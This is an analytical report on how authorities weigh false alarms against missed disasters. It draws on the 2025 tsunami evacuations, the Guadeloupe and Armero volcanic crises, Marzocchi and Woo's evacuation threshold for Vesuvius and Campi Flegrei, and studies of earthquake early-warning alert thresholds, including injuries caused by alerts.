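The preliminary toll in Japan was one dead and 12 injured. The 58-year-old woman who died had told her family she was moving her car to higher ground, but it fell about 20 metres from a road in Mie Prefecture (The Independent's *Japanese woman evacuating amid tsunami warning dies after car falls off road*). Eleven people also went to hospital from shelters and other places with heatstroke. Even if only a fifth of the 2.01 million left, the death rate was about 1 in 400,000 evacuees, compared with roughly 1 in 19,000 when Houston evacuated for Hurricane Rita. Reaching high ground is usually a much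 shorter journey than driving out of a hurricane's path.

Chile evacuated an estimated 1.4 million people in what its interior ministry called perhaps the largest evacuation in the country's history. DW (2025) reported waves of 60 centimetres on the north coast, with no damage or casualties. The highest wave the National Weather Service listed for Chile was 1.12 metres, at Coliumo. The authorities lifted the warning nearly 37 hours after the earthquake (bne IntelliNews' *Chile lifts tsunami alert after Russian earthquake sparks mass evacuation*, 2025). President Gabriel Boric said he had faced pressure to lower the alert, but defended erring on the side of caution.

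The total cost is uncertain. Wood and colleagues' estimates for California work out to about $400 for each resident or worker who has to leave for a day and a half. At that price, evacuating 2 million people would cost about $800 million, or $160 million if only a fifth of them left. Either figure could be far off for Japan, and Chile's lower incomes would reduce the cost per person there.

### Why Hawaii still cleared the whole coast

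In Hawaii, the highest wave was 1.74 metres, at Kahului on Maui. Thousands of people fled Waikīkī, and traffic stopped on major routes, as it had in 1986 (PreventionWeb's *Tsunami warning puts focus on Waikīkī evacuation plan modeled by UH*). An opinion writer in Civil Beat (2025) complained that sirens sounded every hour across all of Oʻahu, even though forecasters had predicted the modest wave well.

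In Civil Beat's *Tsunami Prediction Has Gotten Much Better. Hawaiʻi Just Needs More Data* (2025), Laura Kong, director of the International Tsunami Information Center in Honolulu, gave several reasons why better forecasts had not led to a smaller evacuation. Deep-ocean sensors don't record how a wave behaves when it reaches land. Forecasters can check that part of the forecast at only two coastal stations between the western Pacific and Hawaii, at Midway Atoll and French Frigate Shoals. By the time a wave reaches the second station, it is an hour or less from Kauaʻi, too late to change an evacuation. Officials are also reluctant to cancel a warning unless they are certain nothing will happen.

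Even a perfect forecast might be hard to use. Residents currently look up their house on a map to see whether they should leave. Kong worries that an order covering Lāʻie and Haleʻiwa but not Kahuku, which lies between them, would confuse people who are already frightened.

California has prepared for smaller evacuations by drawing several zones in advance. If a tsunami is more than four hours away, state and federal forecasters can recommend the zone that best fits the predicted flooding. Wood and colleagues tested this with a hypothetical magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Chile, whose waves would take about 12.5 hours to reach California. About 179,000 fewer residents and 159,000 fewer employees would have to evacuate than if the largest zone were cleared. The smaller evacuation would also avoid $122 million in business disruption and $14 million in shelter and household spending, though factories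 could later make up some of their lost production.

These savings match the highest estimates of what a false alarm costs in Hawaii, even though some people would still have to evacuate. But they depend on residents knowing several evacuation zones instead of one, and on the forecast leaving enough margin for error at the edge of each zone.

### Who leaves, and who would leave again

In July 2025, many people in Japan did not obey the order to evacuate. Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026), in *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, surveyed 283 residents of Shingu, where nobody felt strong shaking. Only 18% had evacuated. Among those who believed they were inside the flood zone, the figure was 31%. The city's hazard map shows a worst case of about 14 metres, so it gave residents little help in judging a distant tsunami. Of those who left, 37% went home because they thought the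 tsunami was no longer coming. Returning for that reason was safe this time, but could have been fatal in Hilo in 1960.

In April 2012, many people in the Indonesian province of Aceh evacuated after a strong earthquake that produced no tsunami. In *Societal acceptance of unnecessary evacuation*, McCaughey, Mundzir and colleagues (2017) surveyed 800 people and found that 86% had evacuated and 94% said they would do so again after a similar earthquake. They found no evidence that an unnecessary evacuation makes people less willing to leave the next time.

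The 94% figure measures stated intentions, and Aceh is unusual because the 2004 tsunami had devastated it less than eight years earlier. How frightened people felt during the 2012 earthquake explained their decisions better than their views of the risk or of whether evacuating would work. People who feel the ground shake and remember a disaster may forgive a false alarm easily. The survey is weaker evidence about places like Shingu, where the earthquake was too far away to frighten anyone and most people had stayed at home even before they knew how small the wave would be.

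## Two volcanoes: Guadeloupe in 1976 and Nevado del Ruiz in 1985

An early evacuation for a volcano may last months, while a tsunami evacuation usually ends within a day or two, because a volcano can rumble for a year before it erupts or goes quiet. In 1976 the French authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated about 73,000 people for fear of a major eruption, which did not happen. In 1985 the Colombian authorities had a map showing that mud from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz would bury the town of Armero, but they did not evacuate the residents, and about 22,000 people died there.

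### The evacuation of southern Basse-Terre

La Soufrière is in the south of Basse-Terre, the western half of Guadeloupe. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a normal rate of about 15 earthquakes a month under the volcano. In March 1976 there were 607. On 8 July a steam explosion darkened the area for 20 minutes, and 25,000 people fled without an evacuation order. Nearly all of them returned within two weeks.

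Scientists disagreed about whether fresh magma was rising. If it was, the volcano might produce a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and rock like the one from Mont Pelée that killed about 28,000 people on nearby Martinique in 1902. If heat was only boiling the groundwater, the explosions would mainly threaten people near the summit.

Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the earth physics institute in Paris, believed it was only steam. In mid-July, according to Beauducel (2008), he announced that there was no risk at all to the population, then left the island. On 10 August, John Tomblin, a seismologist based in Trinidad, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption. Together these give a 12.5% chance of a large eruption.

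Two days later, analysts reported that 40% of the latest ash was fresh volcanic glass, a sign of new magma. The prefect, the French government's representative, began evacuating the nearest villages and on 15 August ordered everyone else to leave. By nine that evening about 73,600 people had left, with no injuries, and about 2,000 had refused. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

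The glass turned out to be pumice from an eruption in 1530, which the steam explosions had thrown out again. Tazieff, now back on the island, attacked the report of fresh glass, and in October the institute's board removed him from his post. In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation but advised that people could go home. Officials had begun reopening some areas in September, and the evacuation formally ended on 15 December, although some people stayed away longer.

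La Soufrière produced 26 steam explosions, nine of them after the evacuation ended, and killed nobody. Hincks and colleagues report an estimated cost of $342 million at 1976 exchange rates, or 60% of Guadeloupe's yearly GDP and about $4,600 for each person who left. The estimate excludes uninsured belongings and many lost animals.

Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983), in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*, call the episode a "still-born magmatic eruption", in which heat and gas from magma drove the steam explosions but the magma never reached the surface. Most researchers now prefer this explanation. If it is correct, the evacuation was a false alarm, but a magmatic eruption came close to happening. A rival explanation attributes the explosions to groundwater trapped under pressure, without any change in the magma.

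### The map of Armero

Nevado del Ruiz is more than 5,300 metres high and has an ice cap. Even a small eruption can melt enough ice to send a lahar (a mudflow of water, ash and rock) down the river valleys. In 1845 a lahar killed about 1,000 people and crossed the land where Armero was later built.

Nevado del Ruiz began to show signs of unrest in late 1984. Tomblin, by then working for the United Nations' disaster relief office, inspected it in March 1985 and recommended seismographs, a hazard map and an evacuation plan. The National Academies' *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness* describes what followed. In August the Colombian geological institute, INGEOMINAS, was recording 5 to 20 earthquakes a day, and noted that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time worldwide. Its hazard map of 7 October and a revised version in November both showed mud covering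 all of Armero. The report with the first map gave a 100% chance of catastrophic mudflows if Ruiz erupted.

Members of the Colombian Congress complained that efforts to raise awareness might scare the public, though American investigators later found no evidence that the efforts had done so. On 12 November, geologists climbed to the summit and saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion.

The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs the next day, while cautioning that accounts differ in their details.

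| Time on 13 November | Event |
|---|---|
| About 3 p.m. | A steam explosion sends up a column of ash |
| About 5 p.m. | Ash falls on Armero, and a regional committee names the towns that should prepare to evacuate |
| About 7:30 p.m. | The regional Red Cross reportedly radios an evacuation order to its Armero office |
| Just after 9 p.m. | The main eruption begins |
| About 9:45 p.m. | The regional civil defence director hears of the eruption but cannot reach Armero by radio |
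| About 10:30 p.m. | Nearby towns radio Armero that an "avalanche" is coming |
| After 11 p.m. | The mud reaches Armero |

Few residents heard any of this. Radio announcements and a priest had reportedly told people to stay calm and indoors, and a storm repeatedly cut the electricity throughout the evening. The investigators heard of no systematic effort to warn the town. They estimate that local officials may have had up to an hour and three-quarters to sound a general alarm, and that many people could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. When the mud arrived, the mayor was reportedly telling someone by radio that there was little danger.

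### Who would bear a false alarm

Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, concludes that the government acted responsibly on the whole but was "not willing to bear the economic or political costs" of evacuating early or raising a false alarm. Scientists had foreseen the mudflows but could not give a reliable last-minute warning. Voight therefore calls the catastrophe a calculated risk and blames "cumulative human error", including the bureaucratic delays of the previous year.

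The complaints in Congress support this account of the months before the eruption, but the account explains the last evening less well. The regional committee recommended preparing to evacuate, and the Red Cross may have gone further, but the message reached only a few offices in Armero. A meeting to decide how local officials would warn residents was scheduled for 15 November, two days after the eruption.

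An official who will not risk an early false alarm can still save a town, but only if an alarm works at the last minute. Colombia had such an alarm by 2008, when the volcano Nevado del Huila erupted at 9:45 p.m. Augliere (2016), in *Benchmarks*, reports that more than 4,000 people left the nearby town of Belalcázar, and that a mudflow swept through less than an hour later without killing anyone. Armero had more time to evacuate, because the mud took more than two hours to arrive there.

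### Judging both decisions without the outcome

The absence of a large eruption at Guadeloupe is very weak evidence for Tazieff's view over Tomblin's. The chance of that outcome was 87.5% under Tomblin's estimate and 100% under Tazieff's, so it favours Tazieff by only 8 to 7. It is strong evidence only against the prefect's estimate, which put the chance of no large eruption at 1 in 10,000.

Hincks and colleagues built a Bayesian belief network to work out what the evidence from 1976 supported. This is a diagram that links hidden causes, such as rising magma, to visible signs, such as shallow earthquakes, with a probability on every link. Seven volcanologists supplied the probabilities in 2007. The model gives roughly a 30% chance of a magmatic eruption within three months from early July 1976. The figure is about 40% at the end of August, when "no eruption" is still the most likely outcome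 at 50%. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the decision to evacuate was "rational and defensible".

Their estimate may be too high. The experts had access to three decades of later research, and Hincks and colleagues accept that some probabilities may be inflated. The figure for late August also relies on the mistaken report of fresh glass. None of La Soufrière's five earlier steam eruptions since 1690 led to a magmatic one, which suggests a lower probability, though the earthquakes of 1976 were unusually intense.

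Even Tomblin's 12.5% chance of an eruption could have justified the evacuation. It cost about $1.9 billion in today's money, which equals the value of roughly 136 lives at the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million each. At a 12.5% chance, the evacuation was worth that cost if an eruption would have killed more than about 1,100 of the 73,600 people. At 40%, the threshold falls to about 340 deaths. A flow like Mont Pelée's could have killed far more. The officials had to decide without knowing how long the evacuation would last, so judging them by its final cost also relies on hindsight.

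The same test applies to Armero, because a disaster does not prove that officials were wrong to wait. If the chance of an eruption was 25%, and an eruption would kill 22,000 of the town's 29,000 people, each resident who stayed until the unrest ended had about a 19% chance of dying. Almost any evacuation would have been justified at those odds, even one lasting a year. The 25% is a rough worldwide average with no time limit, but even if it were ten times too high, the risk would still be nearly 2%.

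The case for one night on high ground is stronger still. After the explosion at 3 p.m., officials could reasonably have thought a larger eruption that night unlikely, since none had followed a similar explosion in September. But even if they put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and valued a life at only a hundredth of the US figure, avoiding that risk would be worth about $100 per person, probably more than a night on a hillside would cost. The decision to keep people in Armero was poor even given what officials knew at the time. In Guadeloupe, the decision to evacuate was reasonable if lives there were valued at close to the US figure.

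### A rule for Vesuvius

Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, write that a few people usually make such decisions subjectively, with little numerical help. They propose setting a threshold before a crisis begins. In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (2009), they apply this to Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, the two volcanic areas beside Naples.

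They start from the ordinary cost–loss rule, under which officials evacuate when the probability of an eruption exceeds C/L. Let R be the cost of the evacuation per person, V the value placed on a life, and E the share of residents who would owe their lives to the evacuation if the volcano erupted. Evacuating N people costs NR and saves lives worth ENV, so N cancels out and the threshold is

C/L = (R/V) / E.

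Marzocchi and Woo estimate V from a scheme that offered families €30,000 to move away from Vesuvius, or about €8,600 per person. Vesuvius has had about three large eruptions in 2,000 years, which is a 0.15% chance a year. A pyroclastic flow would cover about 15% of the area, so a resident with 40 years left to live has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption. Paying €8,600 to remove a 1% chance of death implies a value of about €860,000 per life, which they round down to a minimum of €800,000.

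They set R at three months of Italian GDP per person, or about €8,000, so R/V is 0.01. They set E at 10%, because a flow would hit 10% to 20% of the area and some people would not get out in time. The threshold is then 0.01/0.10, or a 10% chance of an eruption.

Many volcanologists would want more evidence than that before calling for an evacuation. Marzocchi and Woo observe that such caution protects scientists from blame for a false alarm but does much less to protect the people living below the volcano.

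The table gives their threshold and the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Marzocchi and Woo's values | 10% |
| The evacuation would save 20% of residents instead of 10% | 5% |
| The evacuation lasts a year instead of three months | 40% |
| A life has the value that the US Department of Transportation uses | about 1% |

Under the rule, different groups can also have different thresholds. Frail people are more likely to die in an eruption and take longer to move, so they should leave earlier. Marzocchi and Woo also argue that giving evacuees food or a living allowance lowers the threshold by reducing their costs. This is true for the evacuees, but taxpayers pay instead, so the total cost to society hardly changes.

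### Which square kilometre to evacuate

Campi Flegrei is a broad volcanic depression west of Naples that could erupt in many places, whereas Vesuvius has one main vent. Marzocchi and Woo divide Campi Flegrei into cells of one square kilometre and estimate the chance that a pyroclastic flow will reach each cell in the next month. A flow would kill nearly everyone in a cell it reached, so E is about 1 and the threshold falls to 1%. This is consistent with the rule for Vesuvius, where a 10% chance of an eruption and a 10% chance of being in the flow's path also give each resident a 1% risk.

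The probability for a cell is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. In a quiet month, the estimated chance of unrest is 0.8%, the chance that magma is causing it is 20%, and the chance that the magma then reaches the surface is 50%, so the chance of an eruption is 1 in 1,250. The estimates for eruption sizes imply that about 44% of eruptions produce a pyroclastic flow, so the chance of a flow anywhere in the area is about 1 in 2,800, far below the threshold.

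Once unrest has begun, the first step is certain, so the chance of a flow rises to about 4.4% if the other values stay the same. A cell then passes the 1% threshold only if at least 23% of possible flows would reach it. Instruments that show where the ground is moving can narrow down the likely vent, which raises the estimated risk for nearby cells and lowers it for distant ones. Better detection therefore shrinks the evacuation area, just as a narrower hurricane forecast does.

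Marzocchi and Woo also ask whether officials who have reached the threshold should wait for the next scientific bulletin, in case the danger is already passing. Under their formula, if the threat is as likely to fall as to rise, officials should evacuate at once if waiting would strand more than an extra 10% of the population. The formula overstates the case for hurrying because it assumes an eruption is certain if the threat rises. If a worse bulletin would mean only a 20% chance of an eruption, evacuating at once would be justified only if waiting would strand an extra 50%.

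### Objections to the rule

There have been too few eruptions to check these probabilities. In *Operational eruption forecasting at high-risk volcanoes*, Selva, Marzocchi and colleagues (2012) list the obstacles to forecasting, including the rarity of eruptions, short records and volcanic systems that cannot be inspected directly. They propose combining measurements and expert models in a formal scheme. If half the experts say 2% and half say 30%, the average is 16%, and the cost–loss rule needs only that average. But the result then depends heavily on the higher estimates and on who chose the experts.

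Marzocchi and Woo argue that a written record of the calculation would at least help an inquiry judge a false alarm by the evidence available at the time. The Guadeloupe prefect might not have been able to justify the figure of 1 in 10,000 if required to show how it was calculated.

A second objection is that evacuations can last much longer than three months and cost more than lost income. Guadeloupe had roughly 325,000 people in 1976, so six months of average income for the evacuees would have been about 11% of GDP. The estimated cost of the evacuation was 60% of GDP, more than five times as much. If the same ratio held near Naples, the evacuation threshold for Vesuvius would rise from 10% to over 50%.

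The probability and the cost also have to cover the same period. Marzocchi and Woo compare a one-month probability for each cell in Campi Flegrei with the cost of a three-month evacuation. A cell with a steady 0.5% monthly risk would stay below their threshold, although its risk over three months is about 1.5%.

Officials can limit the harm an evacuation causes by deciding on it a few weeks at a time. At each review, they would compare the danger in the coming weeks with the harm of keeping people away for that long, and ignore losses already incurred. The Guadeloupe authorities did something similar when they let people back by day and reopened the safer districts first.

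The value assigned to a life is the hardest number to defend, because the payment the government offered near Vesuvius may reflect its budget more than what residents think their safety is worth. Marzocchi and Woo treat their figure as a minimum, which makes 10% an upper limit for the threshold. They accept that the civil protection authorities may need to revise the figure substantially.

Whether the Guadeloupe evacuation was worthwhile depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Marzocchi and Woo's value is about 25 times Italian GDP per person. The same multiple of Guadeloupe's GDP per person would have been about $44,000 in 1976. At that value, the evacuation cost the equivalent of 7,800 lives. Given Tomblin's 12.5% probability of an eruption, it would have been worthwhile only if an eruption would have killed about 62,000 of the 73,600 evacuees. At the US value of a life, the threshold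 would have been 1,100 deaths.

Scaling the value placed on a life to local income makes it harder to justify evacuating poorer people from the same danger. In Guadeloupe, it would also have given French citizens less protection than their fellow citizens in Paris. Scientists can estimate the probability of an eruption, but elected officials should set the value placed on a life, and they can do so more fairly before a crisis than during one.

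### Campi Flegrei in 2026

The ground at Campi Flegrei rises and falls slowly, a movement Italians call bradyseism, and frequent earthquakes have damaged homes in and around Pozzuoli. The volcano's alert scale has four levels (green, yellow, orange and red), based on changes in earthquakes and other physical signals. In August 2026, according to Zazoom's *Allerta vulcanica ai Campi Flegrei cosa significano i livelli e le fasi* (2026), the volcano was in a phase of "medium imbalance", meaning increased risk but not a full emergency. Such a scale indicates how restless the volcano is, but not how many false alarms officials would accept to avoid missing an eruption.

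A red alert would start the evacuation. An official told Longreads that the evacuation would take at least 72 hours, including 12 hours to organise it. The order must therefore come at least three days before an eruption, when the evidence may still be weak. Marzocchi and Woo warn that at some volcanoes the probability of an eruption rises steeply only in the last few days. Faster evacuations would let officials wait for better evidence, as they do with hurricanes. In September 2026, workers installed mobile barriers at road junctions between Pozzuoli and Lago Patria as part of the evacuation plan (Cronaca Flegrea, *Piano di evacuazione*, 2026).

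The government is also paying for measures that do not depend on predicting an eruption. In August the regional government announced €1 million for Pozzuoli, as well as money to house displaced people (Cronaca Flegrea, *Bradisismo, dalla Regione un milione di euro per Pozzuoli*, 2026). In September the national government announced a new ten-year decree for the area (Montagna, *Campi Flegrei, dopo lo stop agli emendamenti il Governo annuncia un nuovo*, 2026). In November residents' committees called the Campi Flegrei decree insufficient (Cronaca Flegrea, *Decreto Campi Flegrei, i cittadini non ci stanno «Provvedimento insufficiente»*, 2026).

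Near the Solfatara crater, residents can receive incentives to move away permanently. A family that moves is safe from a missed eruption there and won't have to evacuate for a false alarm, but it gives up its home to avoid an eruption that may not happen in its lifetime.

People can also mistake such an offer for a warning. On 7 December 2026, Lucia Pappalardo, director of the Vesuvius Observatory, had to explain that there was no emergency at the Solfatara and that the incentives were a long-term precaution (Cronaca Flegrea, *Evacuazione Solfatara, l’INGV precisa*, 2026). Ottopagine's *Campi Flegrei, Ingv* (2026) reports that Pappalardo also denied contradicting the minister responsible, Nello Musumeci. Hincks and colleagues found that the loss of trust had lasted for decades in Guadeloupe, where scientists and officials contradicted one another in public.

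## Earthquake early warning: why alerts are set to sound often

An earthquake alert goes out after the earthquake has begun, seconds before the strong shaking arrives. People usually only need to get under a table for a minute, whereas a volcano evacuation can last months. Because a false alarm causes so little disruption, the ordinary cost–loss rule favours alerting on weak evidence. The case is stronger still because nobody can tell at the start how large an earthquake will become, and two of the same size can shake the same house very differently.

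### How an alert outruns the shaking

An earthquake begins when rock slips at one point on a fault, and the slip then spreads. Its fastest waves, P-waves, travel at about 6 kilometres a second and are usually weak. S-waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second and carry most of the strong shaking. When P-waves reach sensors near the source, software estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, calculates the likely strength of shaking at each distance, and alerts every area where that strength exceeds a threshold. The alert travels over communication networks, far faster than either wave.

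S-waves take about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres from an earthquake. If the alert takes eight seconds to arrive, people there have 21 seconds to act. S-waves reach a town 20 kilometres away in less than six seconds, so its alert would come too late.

Mexico has run a warning system since 1991 and Japan since 2007. The US Geological Survey (USGS) operates the American one, ShakeAlert, which covers California, Oregon and Washington. USGS's *Earthquake early warning* lists precautions that take only seconds, such as taking cover, slowing a train, putting down a saw or stepping back from warehouse racks. In Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, the seismologist Richard Allen, who also works on Google's alerts, says that falling objects have caused over half of past earthquake injuries and that a few seconds' warning could cut injuries by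 more than half.

### What it costs to wait

Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated how much warning a system could give if it measured each earthquake perfectly as it grew and sent alerts without delay. A large earthquake looks like a small one in its first seconds, so even this system could not determine the final magnitude at once. They generously assumed it could do so halfway through the slip.

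Shaking is given here as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Shaking of 2%g is light, and moderate damage begins at around 20%g. An earthquake has to reach about magnitude 6.7 to produce shaking of 2%g at 100 kilometres, and an ideal warning system could recognise that magnitude after 4 seconds. People there would have almost 25 seconds before the S-waves arrived. Producing 10%g at 65 kilometres takes a magnitude 8 earthquake, which the system could not recognise for about 18 seconds. S-waves cover 65 kilometres in about the same time, so the alert would arrive with the shaking.

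The most favourable example is a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off northern California and spreads south along the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco. Strong shaking takes a long time to reach the city, but how much warning people get depends on how much shaking the system must predict before it sends an alert.

| Expected shaking needed for an alert | Warning in San Francisco |
|---|---|
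| 2%g (light) | 48 seconds |
| 5%g | 33 seconds |
| 10%g | 19 seconds |
| 20%g (very strong) | 8 seconds |

At the lowest threshold, the alert goes out when the earthquake has reached about magnitude 7. The earthquake is more likely to stop there than to grow to magnitude 8, so a resident who wants 48 seconds' warning of a rare magnitude 8 has to accept alerts for many earthquakes that stop growing earlier. The highest threshold gives eight seconds' warning. If the system needs two seconds to process and send the alert, and people need three to get under a desk, only three seconds are left.

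A lower threshold gives people close to the source little extra warning. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replays the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023. In the replay, alerts for weak, light and moderate shaking arrive at almost the same time very near the epicentre, because the expected shaking passes all three levels almost at once.

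### Misses that perfect knowledge would not prevent

In a companion study, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) imagined a system that has an earthquake's final magnitude and extent the moment it begins. The strength of shaking at a particular place would still be uncertain, because it depends on the details of the slip, the rock the waves pass through and the soil at the site. The standard deviation of the shaking is about a factor of two, so when the system correctly calculates a typical value of 10%g, the ground will shake at more than 20%g about one time in six.

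In a simulation of 10 million earthquakes scattered across California, a user suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20%g, and the system sends an alert whenever it expects at least that much. Among earthquakes that bring an alert, damage or both, 63% are misses, 25% are correct alerts and 12% are false alarms. The hit rate is therefore only 28%, even though the system makes no mistakes about the earthquake itself. Simulations for San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield gave similar results.

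Misses are so common because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. Earthquakes one magnitude smaller are about ten times as common but still shake the ground half as hard at a given distance. Suppose 100 earthquakes are each expected to shake a house at 20%g. About 50 will exceed that level. About 1,000 earthquakes one magnitude smaller, at the same distance, will be expected to shake it at 10%g, and roughly 160 of those will exceed 20%g without the system sending an alert.

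Real systems make further errors, such as misjudging the magnitude. For a magnitude 6 earthquake 20 kilometres away, Minson and colleagues calculate that an error of half a unit can change the predicted shaking from under 4%g to over 10%g. They also describe newer methods that predict shaking from the shaking already recorded nearby, without estimating a magnitude. These might reduce the variability by about 20%, from a factor of 2 to about 1.7, but many misses would remain.

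### Choosing a threshold

The user can catch more of these earthquakes by acting when the expected shaking is well below the damaging level. To find the best level, Minson and colleagues use a ratio r, the preventable damage divided by the cost of acting, which is the cost–loss ratio turned upside down. Their measure of success is the share of preventable losses that the system saves, after subtracting the cost of every response. It can be written as

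saving = H × [1 − 1/(rA)],

where H is the hit rate and A is the share of alerts that are correct.

An r of 100 might describe someone who can protect themselves at little expense. The study's example for an r of 5 is a printing firm whose presses jam in strong shaking. A jam costs $1,000, and stopping the presses costs $200. The table compares four thresholds for users who suffer damage when shaking exceeds 20%g. The savings of 28% and 80% come from the study, and the other savings and the 84% hit rate follow from the formula.

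| Expected shaking needed for an alert | Chance of damaging shaking at that level | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Saving if r = 100 | Saving if r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6%g | 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 20%g | 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 8.2%g | 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 6.4%g | 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

For the user with the cheap precaution, lowering the threshold from 20%g to 6.4%g nearly triples the saving, although 79% of the alerts are then false. Under the cost–loss rule, this user should act at an even lower threshold, a 1% chance of damage, or an expected 4%g. The printing firm should act at a 20% chance, or about 11%g. At 6.4%g, false alarms would cost the firm almost as much as it saved from correct alerts.

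Different users need different alert thresholds. A phone alert to the public can have a low threshold, while a factory can connect its machines to the same data and set a higher one. Some users may be better off ignoring alerts altogether. Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning is a good tool for nuclear plants, because an emergency reactor shutdown costs more than $250 million.

The number of false alarms over a lifetime would still be modest, because strong earthquakes are rare. According to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, a system with an excellent chance of catching shaking that occurs twice a decade would probably raise about four false alarms per decade.

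Saunders, Minson and Baltay (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, tested alert thresholds against maps of shaking from 143 real earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3. They found that if ShakeAlert alerts only the area where a given intensity is predicted, the area will be too small, even when the magnitude and location are accurate. A lower threshold enlarges the area but adds false alarms, which they call "precautionary alerts". Their best thresholds gave the longest warnings and the most correct alerts, while confining most precautionary alerts to places where people would probably still feel shaking.

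That is a stricter standard than the cost–loss rule, which would accept an alert followed by no noticeable shaking if taking cover was easy enough. Saunders and colleagues in effect give some weight to annoyance and lost trust, which Minson's formula leaves out unless r includes them.

Public pressure has also lowered alert thresholds. Popular Science reports that Los Angeles reduced its threshold to intensity 3, or weak shaking, in 2019 after residents complained that they had received no alert. ShakeAlert's minimum for delivering alerts is also weak shaking, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026). When a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck rural Mendocino County on 24 June 2026, more than a million people received an alert, some as far south as Modesto (CBS News).

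People in San Francisco hardly felt the earthquake. The alert put its magnitude at 6.0 (Barmann, 2026, *Bay Area Wakes Up to Yet Another Earthquake Alert*). An overestimate of 0.4 units raises the predicted shaking by about 30%, so the error somewhat widened the area alerted, but many distant residents would probably have received an alert anyway.

### When taking cover causes injuries

The case for a low alert threshold depends on taking cover having almost no downside. But people startled by an alarm can fall or run into things, and an alert sent to a million phones creates many chances for such accidents. Researchers could estimate this harm in Israel because the country has records of people who hurt themselves while responding to missile alerts.

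In *Truaa Earthquake Early Warning System for Israel*, Nof, Yagoda-Biran and Zwebner (2023) used two years of records to measure the uncertainty in estimates from Truaa, the national warning system. They applied that uncertainty to the earthquakes of 2010 to 2020, then used the injuries from missile alerts to estimate how many people unnecessary earthquake alerts would hurt. The expected injuries were about a tenth of the potential harm from giving people less time to react.

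If so, unnecessary alerts would have to cause about ten times as many injuries before waiting became the safer policy. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off*, a fuller account of the work, also finds that urgent alerts have much lower injury costs than delayed ones. Even after counting the injuries alerts cause, it supports alerting more often and argues for considering a lower magnitude threshold. Israel currently alerts affected areas from magnitude 4.5 and the whole country from magnitude 6, according to The Media Line's *Earthquake Alerts To Begin at 4.5 Magnitude, Israel's Home Front Command Says*.

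The comparison's figure of a tenth could be much too high or much too low, because the harm from delay depends heavily on how often destructive earthquakes occur, and ten years is a short period for judging that.

*Injuries while seeking shelter during air-raid sirens* (Alpert, Nerlander and colleagues) covers 1,155 ambulance responses to injuries and anxiety during sirens in two wars. Responses averaged 0.06 per siren in 2021 and 0.15 in 2023. Women accounted for 72% of the physical injuries, and patients over 75 made up a larger share of the responses in 2023 than in 2021. Many people never call an ambulance, so the true toll is higher. One Haifa hospital treated all 174 patients in *Falls and Injuries After Heading to a Bomb Shelter* (Palatchi Oldak, Trior Simonovich and colleagues, 2026).

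A rough calculation shows how far such injuries might move the best threshold. Suppose each siren reached 10,000 people. The 2023 rate would then mean 15 ambulance calls per million people alerted. If each call represents $100,000 of harm, injuries cost $1.50 per person alerted, and a minute of lost time adds perhaps 50 cents. Suppose also that taking cover before damaging shaking prevents one equally serious injury for every 500 people, a benefit of $200 per person. If damage begins at 20%g and the variability is that from the 2019 study, the best thresholds are as follows.

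| Costs counted | Chance of damaging shaking needed | Expected shaking needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time only | 0.25% | 2.9%g |
| Lost time and injuries | 1% | 4.0%g |
| Lost time and ten times as many injuries | 7.8% | 7.5%g |

These inputs are guesses, but changing them has little effect on the threshold. Counting injuries quadruples the cost of an alert but raises the threshold by only about 1%g. Even with ten times as many injuries, the threshold for taking cover is well under half the level of shaking that causes damage.

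However, all three thresholds are above the weak shaking at which ShakeAlert starts sending alerts. An alert at that level makes sense mainly because the earthquake may still be growing or the first estimate may be too low. The calculation ignores both possibilities. If neither applied, many of the people who received the Mendocino alert would have been slightly better off without it.

Evidence from missile alerts probably overstates the danger of responding to an earthquake alert, since running to a shelter is riskier than crouching beside a desk. Alpert and colleagues suggest that messages telling people to stay calm and move carefully could prevent injuries. This advice would make false alarms less harmful without changing the alert threshold, and it would help older people most.

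Israel's first public earthquake alert was false. On 26 October 2024, the Israeli army set off 370 tons of explosives in an underground facility in southern Lebanon. Schardong, Kurzon and colleagues report in *Earthquake early-warning alert in Israel due to a 370-ton explosion* that the blast was equivalent to a magnitude 3.6 earthquake. Four seconds after the blast, Israel's early-warning system, Truaa, estimated its magnitude at 5.2 and placed it about 25 kilometres from its true location. More than a million people received the alert.

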